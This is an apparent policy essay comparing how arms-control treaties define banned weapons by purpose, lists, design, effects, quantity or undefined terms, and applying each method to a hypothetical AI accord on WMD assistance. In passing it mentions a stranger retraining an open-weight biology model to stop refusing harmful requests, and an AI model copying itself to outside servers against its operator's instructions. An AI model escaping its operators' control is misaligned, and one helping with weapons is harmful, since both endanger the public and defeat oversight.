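Governments have banned weapons by treaty since the nineteenth century, and many of those weapons were closely related to peaceful items that nobody wanted to ban. The treaties use six main techniques to set the limits of a ban. They may ban items according to the purpose for which someone holds them, what they were designed to do, their effects, or their quantity, or they may list the banned items. A few leave the key term undefined. Most treaties combine two or more of these techniques, and each technique has an AI equivalent. The open-weight biology model from the previous section is a useful test case. A company publishes it in March, and in September a stranger retrains a copy and uses it to make a pathogen.

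### Purpose: the general-purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. In Article I, which names no specific diseases, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins if their type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means disease-preventing). Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion. It bans a whole class of items except those held for a permitted purpose.

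The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore keep a small stock of anthrax to test a vaccine, which a complete ban on anthrax would prevent. Because the treaty does not rely on a list of pathogens, the same test applies to any that genetic engineers create later.

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, toxic chemicals are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if their types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. Chlorine is therefore legal in a waterworks but counts as a weapon in an artillery shell. The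 condition on quantities gives inspectors something to measure. A government can keep a little nerve agent to test gas masks, but it could not justify several tonnes that way.

A recent accusation shows how broadly the treaties' wording applies. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands accused Russia of killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, with epibatidine, a poison from South American dart frogs. They said laboratory analysis had confirmed the poison in samples from his body, as PBS News' *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin* reported. Russia's representative at the OPCW called the claims absurd, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). The biological treaty names no toxins, and the strictest of the chemical treaty's lists names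 only ricin and saxitoxin, as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains. Yet both treaties cover epibatidine, natural or synthetic, according to the Lieber Institute's legal analysis *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026), so the dispute is about what happened rather than whether a frog poison can be a weapon. The five governments took their complaint to the OPCW because the biological treaty has no body to investigate it.

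The criterion is weakest where states can dispute what a permitted purpose covers. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement. The parties did not reject that argument until 2021, when they voted to treat the spraying of such chemicals as inconsistent with the law enforcement exception. Russia voted against.

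An AI accord could copy this structure by banning AI systems except where their holders intend them for permitted purposes and the systems' capabilities and safeguards are consistent with those purposes. The stranger would be in breach from September, whatever the method of retraining. The wording would also cover kinds of AI that nobody has built yet.

A criterion based on purpose works less well for a company with a general-purpose AI model. An inspector can ask what a tank of chlorine is for because it has one purpose at a time, but a general-purpose model serves millions of people at once, for almost every purpose. The number of copies is no evidence of what the owner intends either, since anyone with one copy can make a thousand at almost no cost. The type of model can still be evidence of intent. For example, a developer would struggle to justify training a customer-service model on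 data about spreading pathogens through the air. The criterion therefore suits specialised models, and particular uses of general ones, better than it suits the general models themselves.

### Lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lists chemicals in three schedules, the first of which contains the most toxic known warfare agents and the key ingredients for making them. Under Article II, the schedules identify chemicals for verification, so governments have to declare them and inspectors check them. An unlisted chemical still counts as a weapon if someone intends to use it as one.

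The Novichok nerve agents tested this arrangement. The Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War, before the treaty existed, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Publications had discussed them for years but gave inconsistent chemical structures. When the OPCW's scientific advisers reviewed the subject in 2011, they had no information that could confirm what these publications said, according to Kelle (2022) in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. Kelle worked at the OPCW during most of the events that followed.

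In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. A second poisoning with the same chemical that June was fatal. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, which was not on the schedules.

In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two broad families of chemicals to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. By one count that leaves out some variants, the families include about 300 billion possible molecules. Russia objected that some of these might not be very toxic, and that two families might still not be enough. Its own proposal had five groups, and its versions of the same two families contained seven chemicals in total. Russia eventually dropped one group, which the OPCW had found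 did not meet the criteria for listing, and the parties adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2019) and were the first to the schedules since the treaty entered into force.

That August, someone poisoned Navalny, who survived, with another Novichok that was not on the updated schedules. The new entries had focused on agents with one type of chemical branch, and this one had a different type, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control*. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. But neither gap made a Novichok legal. The Center points out that the treaty already prohibited all of these chemicals because they have no legitimate use. Listing them made it easier to check compliance and control exports.

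A list in an AI accord could name forbidden capabilities, test tasks or individual models. Drafters would have to choose between narrow entries and entries that cover whole families, the same choice that divided Russia and the United States. An entry that named a single biology model would not cover a copy that someone else had retrained. An entry for "this model and any model derived from it" would cover the copy, but also thousands of harmless versions that hospitals and universities had adapted for their own work. Someone could also train a new model on the first one's answers, and parties would then dispute whether the new model counts as "derived".

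The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules went unchanged for 23 years and still covered most of the agents that worried governments. A list of banned AI systems would probably become outdated sooner, because developers release new models every few weeks. The Novichok case also suggests that a treaty can safely use a list only alongside a general ban. If the convention had banned only the scheduled chemicals, it would not have forbidden the ones used to poison Skripal and Navalny.

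### Design purpose

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, adopted in October 1995, bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", to blind people permanently. No government would have accepted a ban on all military lasers, because armies also use them to measure distances and mark targets.

That clumsy phrase settled a disagreement. Doswald-Beck (1996), who took part in the negotiations as a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes them in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. The American, French and British governments were ready to support a ban but read its most important word in three different ways. The American delegation wanted the words "specifically designed" and explained that they covered a laser with blinding as only one of its functions. The French delegation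 understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second use. Britain preferred "primarily". The ICRC urged the delegates to write the American explanation into the text, and they did.

The protocol's drafters did less well with "permanent blindness". The protocol equates it with visual acuity below 20/200, meaning that a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. An eye specialist told delegates that this scale measures blur, mainly from cataracts, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. The specialist recommended testing whether the victim could still function. Several delegations insisted on a number anyway, to establish whether someone had violated the protocol, and one added that its weapons designers needed it. The drafters kept the figure, although they knew it was unsuitable, because no other internationally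 recognised measure existed. Drafters who want a test score in an AI accord may also have to accept an unsuitable measure because no other is recognised.

Design purpose is easier to prove than a state of mind, because designers and salespeople leave documents. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was marketing a portable laser with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major application. An American rifle-mounted laser was a harder case. Its makers said it was for use against optical sights, but it could blind people up to a kilometre away. The protocol exempts blinding that is incidental to using lasers against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this exemption cannot cover a laser aimed at someone's binoculars, because the beam passes through the lenses without damaging them and destroys the person's eyes.

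Even so, the early results were good. The US Army halted the rifle laser in October 1995, and there were signs that Norinco had withdrawn its product. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), which argues for a treaty on autonomous weapons, cites the protocol as proof that states can ban a dual-use technology in advance without harming its peaceful uses, such as eye surgery. But states gave up relatively little, because few armies had such weapons and the protocol does not prohibit production. Ten states wanted a production ban, but four objected that it would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate.

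A ban on AI models "specifically designed" to help with WMD would cover the stranger's copy, which the stranger retrained to give that help, but not the March release. Adding "or as one of their functions" would not extend the ban to that release, because the company never meant weapons help to be a function. The model learned it along with the rest of biology. A developer could also describe a weapons-design tool as software for testing defences, much as the rifle laser was officially for use against sights.

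The protocol's second article is more useful for the company's case. It requires states to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid blinding people when their armies use other lasers. An accord could likewise ban models designed for weapons work and require precautions for all other capable models. The EU's new ban on abusive images has a similar structure. States would still need to decide which precautions are feasible for a model that nobody can recall.

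### Effects

The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which opened for signature in 1977, is about turning nature into a weapon. Parties may not use techniques that manipulate natural processes to damage another party, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators also agreed on what those words mean. The Federation of American Scientists' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* reproduces their understandings, which belong to the negotiating record and not to the treaty itself:

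| Word | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| Widespread | An area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres |
| Long-lasting | A period of months, or approximately a season |
| Severe | Serious or significant disruption or harm to people's lives, to natural or economic resources, or to other assets |

The first two definitions give rough measurements, while the third mostly replaces one adjective with others. Small operations, such as clearing fog from an airfield, fall below the threshold and are not banned. The ICRC (2026) also lists a hostile purpose and damage to another party as separate conditions, so a government that devastated only its own territory would not be in breach.

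The negotiators had good reason to say that the understandings apply only to ENMOD, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, also from 1977, uses similar words differently. It bans methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the environment. An attack must meet all three conditions, and "long-term" is usually taken to mean decades. Borrowing familiar words from another treaty could easily bring the wrong meaning into an AI accord.

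ENMOD has had little practical effect. According to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, its 78 parties last held a review conference in 1992, and fewer than ten supported another when the UN asked. Attempts to clarify or remove the words "widespread", "long-lasting" and "severe" failed during the original talks and at the review conferences. Jarose's *A Sleeping Giant* reports that critics call the treaty a "toothless tiger" because most scholars think it covers only artificially triggered natural disasters, a weapon that no state ever developed. One scholar concluded that the treaty did not cover Iraq's destruction of oil wells in the Gulf War because Iraq had not manipulated a natural process.

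Jarose traces this narrow reading largely to a list of examples in the understandings, such as earthquakes, tsunamis and cyclones. The negotiators wrote that the list was not exhaustive, but readers treated it as a guide to the treaty's scope. States have since accepted that widespread use of herbicides may violate ENMOD, which supports Jarose's broader interpretation. The negotiators also agreed that hostile use of a technique to cause any listed event could reasonably be expected to reach the threshold, so a state hit by an artificial tsunami would not have to measure the flooded area to show that the threshold was met. An AI accord could similarly list events that are presumed serious enough to meet its threshold, such as a model copying itself to outside computers against its operator's instructions.

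Without such presumptions, an effects test fits AI badly. If an accord banned AI incidents with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, as ENMOD defines those terms, a stray copy of a model that sat unnoticed on one server for six months might count as long-lasting, though it had harmed nobody. Changing "or" to "and" would exclude that copy, but it would also exclude the stranger's pathogen if it killed 60 people in one town within a fortnight. Square kilometres are also a poor measure for software, because a model running in a single building may be more dangerous than one running on 300 servers in a dozen countries.

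### Quantities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear programmes to detect whether a state has diverted material to weapons. To judge how much missing material matters, it uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235 (the fissile isotope), it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

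Inspectors use these figures to decide how sensitive their measurements have to be, not to define a banned item. Japan legally owns tonnes of plutonium, while a state that secretly diverted 4 kilograms to a weapons project would be in breach despite staying below the threshold. Critics have long considered the figures too high, since the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium and later designs can use less, but the IAEA has kept them. Inspectors can plan around any figure if everyone uses the same one, but a figure that is too high leads people to overestimate how much time remains before a state could build a bomb.

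The nearest AI equivalent is a compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the proposed maximum.

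Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as dangerous in ten years as they are today, barring improvements in bomb design, but 10^24 computing operations will become more dangerous as developers find better algorithms and data. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research. Finke (2026) likewise argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap on computing power below what developers commonly use would not pause AI development.

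A fixed limit on computing can loosen quickly even if the accord's text stays the same. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a quarter every year (an invented rate). After one year, a run of 10^24 operations would produce what had taken 4 × 10^24 when the limit was set. After three years, it would produce what had taken 6.4 × 10^25, so the limit would in effect be 64 times looser.

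Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium by weighing what remains and comparing it with the records. Someone who steals an AI model copies it and leaves the original in place. The thief gets the benefit of the whole training run by downloading a file, and retraining the model to stop refusing harmful requests might take too little computing to reach any treaty threshold. A limit on computing can help governments identify who is able to build a frontier model from scratch, but it reveals very little about who has one.

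### Leaving the key term undefined

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is probably the most important arms control treaty. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", but the treaty does not define "nuclear weapons" or "manufacture". It is exact only about which states count as nuclear-weapon states, which it defines as those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

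The NPT does not define "nuclear weapon", and the omission did little harm. Five countries had tested one by 1968, when the treaty opened for signature, and nobody doubted what the term meant. A definition might have made things worse. Latin American governments included one in their 1967 regional treaty, describing a device that releases nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has characteristics suited to "warlike purposes". Argentina and Brazil long argued that this treaty allowed them to set off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. The NPT left no room for that argument because it also covers "other nuclear explosive devices".

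The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not say where the "manufacture" of a nuclear weapon begins, although Sweden raised the question during the negotiations. A weapons programme starts with theoretical studies, then produces plutonium or enriched uranium, and ends with the assembly of a device. Most of the early steps look the same in a civil programme. In 1968 William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency, told the Senate that manufacture would include building a prototype or making components that could only be relevant to a nuclear explosive, but not enriching uranium for a peaceful programme under international safeguards. He added that evidence that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. This was the American view and did not bind other states. It also reintroduced a test of purpose, which the treaty's wording had left out.

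Iran's case shows how much room for dispute the undefined term "manufacture" leaves. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive, and that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. Whether that amounts to manufacture is still debatable. Negotiators of the nuclear deal that Iran agreed to the same year had a particular country and suspicion in mind, so they replaced the undefined term with a list of precursor activities that Iran would not undertake, including using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices.

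Like the NPT, which does not define "manufacture", the Paris Call of November 2026 refers to "loss of control" without defining it. This made both easier to sign. Governments that disagreed about every stage of manufacture still agreed on the end result, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. But nobody has seen an irreversible loss of control over AI, and experts could disagree about whether one was already under way. The NPT's vagueness also mattered less because nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors could track without first settling what "manufacture" meant. Tracking large clusters of AI chips might similarly help inspectors monitor training, but not a finished model that anyone can copy.

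### Vague and precise wording in practice

Precise wording is easier to apply, but it tends to miss the risk it was meant to cover, either from the start or as circumstances change. Finke describes this trade-off in the conditions for relaxing an AI agreement's limits, where a less ambiguous condition usually captures the risk less accurately. The treaties show the same trade-off. The blindness figure measured the wrong kind of injury, and the updated schedules missed a relative of the agents that had prompted the update. The Biological Weapons Convention was written before genetic engineering, but its general wording still covers the products of genetic engineering.

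But general wording helps only if governments have roughly the same thing in mind. They did for "nuclear weapon" but not for "specifically designed", and the difference became clear only after a direct question. The most successful texts put a general rule first and precise rules under it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its criterion and its schedules. Human Rights Watch recommends the same structure for autonomous weapons, with a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, followed by narrower prohibitions. It argues that a duty about conduct lasts longer than one about a technology because drafters don't have to foresee every invention.

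A treaty's wording cannot make a government comply. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three states that kept its official copies. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and hid the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. The programme was still running in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain and described it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

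The treaty lacked a way to establish the facts during the 13 years between the Sverdlovsk leak and Yeltsin's admission. A better definition would not have prevented the Soviet programme. Tonnes of weaponised smallpox have no peaceful justification on any reading of Article I, and Soviet officials never claimed otherwise. They lied about the facts, which suggests that the wording had left them no legal argument worth making. The clear wording also meant that once the facts came out, nobody had to debate whether the programme was illegal.

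The permitted purposes did give the Soviet programme some cover. Vaccine research and weapons research can use the same strains and equipment, so a visitor to a Biopreparat institute could see a good deal without seeing proof of weapons work. AI would make such work easier to hide. The Soviet programme needed fermenters, test ranges and a large workforce, and people died downwind of one of its factories. If a government secretly retrained a biology model for weapons work, the result would be a file on a server, stored beside an almost identical file that its vaccine researchers use every day.

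## Which weapons count, and what help with them is already illegal

The term "weapons of mass destruction" has had an official meaning since 1948, when the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments defined it to specify which weapons were outside its remit. The commission listed atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons (now called radiological weapons) and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also included "any weapons developed in the future which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the other weapons listed, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990).

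That open-ended clause is hard to apply because the listed weapons differ so much. The Hiroshima bomb killed around 100,000 people. The sarin that a Japanese cult released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13. A new weapon that could kill 500 people would be far less deadly than the Hiroshima bomb but far deadlier than the Tokyo attack, and the commission did not say which comparison matters. In 1977 the General Assembly loosened the clause a little with a resolution that refers to future weapons that "might have" comparable characteristics, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024).

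The definition that Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, proposed to the commission listed no specific weapons. It would have covered any invention that could cause destruction "on the scale of a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake", according to TIME's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date*. This would have been even harder to apply, because a flood can kill anywhere from nobody to hundreds of thousands of people.

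National definitions can be much wider. *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (U.S. Code, 2020), part of the American criminal code, covers any weapon involving a biological agent or toxin, any weapon designed or intended to kill or seriously injure people with toxic chemicals, and any weapon designed to release dangerous radiation. It also covers any "destructive device", which another section of the code defines to include ordinary bombs, grenades and mines. The law sets no minimum scale of harm, and prosecutors used it to charge the surviving Boston Marathon bomber after two home-made pressure-cooker bombs killed three people in 2013.

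This breadth helps prosecutors, who need to show only that someone used such a weapon "without lawful authority". It would not work in an accord that forbids uses of AI under all circumstances, because armies use grenades and mines lawfully and few governments would promise never to use AI in designing them.

### Three borderline cases

Suppose attackers shut down a national power grid in winter. If engineers restore it in two days, perhaps a few dozen people die. If the attackers destroy large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, untreated water, failing hospitals and the cold might kill thousands. Lindsay's wording would probably include the long blackout. The 1948 wording might too, if software can be a weapon and deaths from a loss of electricity are part of its "destructive effect". But the same malicious code could cause either blackout, depending on how well the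 engineers respond, so nobody could classify it in advance. The American definition excludes the code in both cases, since software is neither a bomb nor a poison. The Beijing scientists and California's legislators avoided the problem by dealing with cyberattacks separately from WMD.

High-yield conventional explosives existed long before 1948, so the clause on future weapons does not cover them. They are also far weaker than nuclear weapons. The MOAB, one of the most powerful conventional bombs in the American arsenal, explodes with the force of about 11 tonnes of TNT, compared with about 15,000 tonnes at Hiroshima. But they can be deadlier than chemical weapons. A truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, far more than the Tokyo attack did in the same year.

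AI companies seem to have noticed this. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) reports that Anthropic advertised a single job covering both chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. A company can sensibly refuse to help its customers with either, but an accord has to leave room for the use of explosives in mining, demolition and lawful military operations.

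Swarms of autonomous drones arguably fit the 1948 wording best. They are a new kind of weapon, and 10,000 drones, each carrying a small explosive charge, could plausibly kill thousands of people. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms should be classed as WMD because they can be made large enough to exceed any casualty threshold and cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

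Neither reason is conclusive. Artillery can also pass any threshold if an army has enough of it. The 1948 definition does not mention the ability to tell soldiers from civilians, and drones may get better at this anyway. The classification would also bring an unresolved dispute into the accord. Bruun and colleagues report that at the end of 2024, states still disagreed about how to describe the human role in targeting, which weapon systems to include and whether the definition should require the weapons to be "lethal". Russia and Türkiye wanted a definition before any discussion of rules. A swarm that sprays nerve agent is a much easier case, because it is a chemical weapon regardless of the drones' design.

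A closed list of nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons therefore seems the better choice for an AI accord, with cyberattacks and autonomous weapons under separate headings. The parties would have to amend the list if somebody invented a comparable weapon, but they would know what they had promised.

Nuclear weapons are difficult to cover even with a closed list. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid its five nuclear-weapon states to maintain their arsenals, and their laboratories rely heavily on computing to do so. Those states would almost certainly reject a ban on all AI help with nuclear weapons. They would more easily accept a ban on AI help with activities that existing treaties prohibit, but it would have the same gaps as those treaties.

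### The existing duties not to help

Governments have already promised not to help others obtain these weapons. The promises differ in whom they bind and whose weapons they cover.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Whose activity it covers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I(1)(d) | Parties | "Anyone" | Help with any activity the convention prohibits, including use |
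| Biological Weapons Convention, Article III | Parties | States, groups of states and international organisations | Help with manufacture or acquisition |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Parties | Anyone in the party's territory or under its jurisdiction or control | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Help with manufacture, acquisition or control |
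| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article II | Non-nuclear-weapon parties | Their own | Manufacture or acquisition, and seeking or receiving help with manufacture |
| Security Council Resolution 1540, paragraph 1 | All states | Non-state actors | Support for any step from development to use |
| Security Council Resolution 1540, paragraph 2 | All states, through national laws | Non-state actors | The same steps, plus assisting or financing them |

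The chemical convention has the broadest wording. Each party promises never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids to a party (*CWC Treaty*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The recipient of the help could be an individual, a terrorist group or any government, including one that never joined the convention.

Article III of the biological convention forbids transfers of weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on assistance names only "any State, group of States or international organizations". UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, a summary by a UN disarmament centre, paraphrases the article more broadly, as a promise not to help "anyone" make or acquire biological weapons. The parties have affirmed at review conferences that the article covers recipients at every level, including sub-national ones. This closes most of the gap in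 practice, but the words of the treaty have not changed. Article III also does not mention use, so helping someone spray a pathogen they already have is outside its literal terms.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same split between transfers and assistance, and it matters more here. Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone. It also bars them from assisting a non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make one, but it does not mention assistance to terrorists. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to seek or receive help with manufacture, but the article does not expressly bar them from giving it. If an AI company in Germany helped a foreign government with warhead design, neither article would directly address the German government's role.

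*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) filled some of these gaps. The Council adopted it on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which, a Chatham House briefing paper explains, allowed it to lay down binding rules. These rules apply to every state, including those outside the treaties. States must not give any support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use such weapons, or to assist or finance anyone in doing so.

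The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. An AI company will normally meet that definition, and so will a terrorist. A scientist in a government weapons laboratory will not, so the treaties govern help to that laboratory.

None of the four texts requires states to outlaw help with radiological weapons, although these weapons have been on the UN's list since 1948. A separate 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism requires its parties to criminalise making a radioactive device with intent to kill or seriously injure, and being an accomplice to it. No general treaty bans radiological weapons in the way that treaties ban chemical and biological ones. An AI accord that covered all CBRN weapons would therefore extend the law on radiological weapons, even if its drafters meant only to restate it.

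The clauses on assistance also do not specify whether the helper must know what the help is for. The definition of a chemical weapon depends on the recipient's purpose in holding the chemical, not on the helper's purpose. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that assists another state's wrongful act is responsible only if it knows the circumstances. That principle covers help between governments, so each country has had to choose its own test for companies and individuals.

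### A stranger asks a question

Suppose an American company runs a model on its own servers. A stranger abroad, who works for no government and is planning an attack, asks the model how to keep a nerve agent stable in storage. The model gives a correct and useful answer. (How useful an answer has to be before it counts as assistance is a separate problem.)

The US government has probably not broken its promise under Article I(1)(d). Under international law, a private company's conduct normally counts as the state's own only if the state directed or controlled it, and here no official had anything to do with the answer. The case for a breach would be stronger if a ministry had commissioned the model for this kind of work.

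The government must regulate the company. Article VII of the chemical convention requires each party to ban people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention bans states from doing, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. Resolution 1540 separately requires a law against assisting non-state actors. The United States has such laws, so it has formally met these obligations. If the question had been about a pathogen, Article IV of the biological convention would require the government to "prohibit and prevent" weapons work within its jurisdiction. But the stranger is working abroad, and the article does not list assistance among the activities to prevent.

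The treaties place no duties directly on companies, so the company's obligations depend on national law. The American chemical weapons statute applies to anyone who "knowingly" assists. Another American law forbids teaching someone to make or use a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information for a violent crime, or knows that the recipient does. The company's staff never saw the question, and the model is not a person whose knowledge a court could examine. A prosecutor would struggle to convict the company unless it had some warning about this customer.

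The outcome might differ elsewhere. Kiribati's chemical weapons law, reproduced on PacLII, a database of Pacific island law, applies to anyone who assists "intentionally or recklessly", with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment or a fine of $1 million. Recklessness usually means taking a risk that one knows to be unreasonable. The company might be reckless if its own tests had shown that the model answered such questions and it released the model anyway. Pakistan's ordinance, available on the website Derechos, provides only that no person shall assist, encourage or induce another, without specifying a mental state. Read literally, it could cover a company that took every precaution, although courts often require some degree of fault for serious crimes. All three laws implement the same sentence of the treaty.

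These laws do not require the company to test the model for weapons knowledge before release, make it refuse dangerous questions, check who its customers are or report suspicious conversations. A prosecutor can act only once someone has assisted or tried to assist a weapons project, and must then prove what the company knew. This may put a careful company in a worse position than a careless one, because its test results are evidence of what it knew. Courts in some countries treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but that applies only to a company that avoided confirming a specific suspicion, not to one that never thought to run a test.

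The gap is even wider for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot see who is using it or what they ask. Governments could try to use paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540, which requires export controls on "related materials", including technology on national control lists. But a state would first have to put model weights on its list, and export control laws usually exempt information that is already public.

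### The chemical weapons organisation's report on AI

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, has studied these problems in more detail than any other treaty body. A group of 15 experts from 14 countries worked on them throughout 2025 with funding from the EU and the United States, and China hosted a meeting in Shanghai. Their conclusions, in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), are advice to the organisation and do not bind its member states.

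The experts found that AI was already changing the parts of chemistry that matter most to the convention. Programs can plan how to make a molecule and predict how poisonous it will be, which could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a toxic chemical. In one experiment, researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model and it generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some related to known warfare agents. Someone still has to make the chemical, but the experts also considered laboratories that carry out experiments by remote control. If a customer can design a molecule with one service and order its synthesis from another, without handling the ingredients, authorities who monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment will see only part of the process.

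Several of the group's 16 recommendations concern the companies behind these tools. The group recommended that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of vendors, paying special attention to tools the public can use without an identity check, and try to make vendors aware of the risks. It recommended that the OPCW build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific publishers, and draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries, sensitive requests through anonymous connections, or rapid work on new precursor chemicals without an obvious reason. The group also described stronger measures that the OPCW could encourage vendors to take, including identity checks, filters that block attempts to design banned chemicals, and tests for dangerous capabilities before release.

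The organisation can offer little more than encouragement, because it has no power over AI developers. Sofi points out that the OPCW cannot compel a private company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for review, disclose its internal test results or consult anyone before releasing a new version. Its legal relationship is with its 193 member states. A member that suspects another of non-compliance can request an inspection of any location in that state's territory, which in principle could include a company's offices. But no member made such a request in the convention's first 25 years, and the procedure is for investigating suspected breaches rather than routinely checking software.

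### Clarifying the old law or adding new duties

Some diplomats and analysts would rather build on the existing treaties than start again. Lewis (*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, 2026) calls demands for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons disconnected from reality, and asks what would be needed to supplement agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Lewis argues that a new agreement requires the major powers to see the same threat and want to address it, and that each additional participant makes success less likely. Lewis also considers the threat smaller than campaigners suggest, on the grounds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use without infecting the attacker, and that AI does not change this.

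The political part of this argument has weakened a little since Lewis made it in August, because the United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue in September. The part about use is also doubtful. An attacker who wants to start a pandemic, or who does not expect to survive, may not care about infection. Anthrax letters also killed five people in the United States in 2001, contrary to Lewis's claim that nobody has used a biological weapon outside a salad bar and a subway car.

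The parties to the chemical convention could declare that "assist, in any way" includes assistance through an AI system. This clarification would need no new treaty and would apply to almost every country, including the United States, China and Russia. The parties set a precedent in 2021, when they settled the meaning of the law enforcement exception by a vote, over Russia's objection. Clarifying the biological convention would be harder because its parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a declaration.

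Such a declaration would settle whether a chatbot's answer can be assistance. It would not change the knowledge requirement in American law or oblige any company to find out what its model can do. The parties could also agree that the "necessary" measures under Article IV of the biological convention now include testing models before release. That would effectively give governments a new duty, and those that opposed a new treaty would probably oppose the new reading for the same reasons. Radiological weapons would still have no equivalent agreement to reinterpret, and interpretation alone would not overcome the Non-Proliferation Treaty's narrow wording on assistance.

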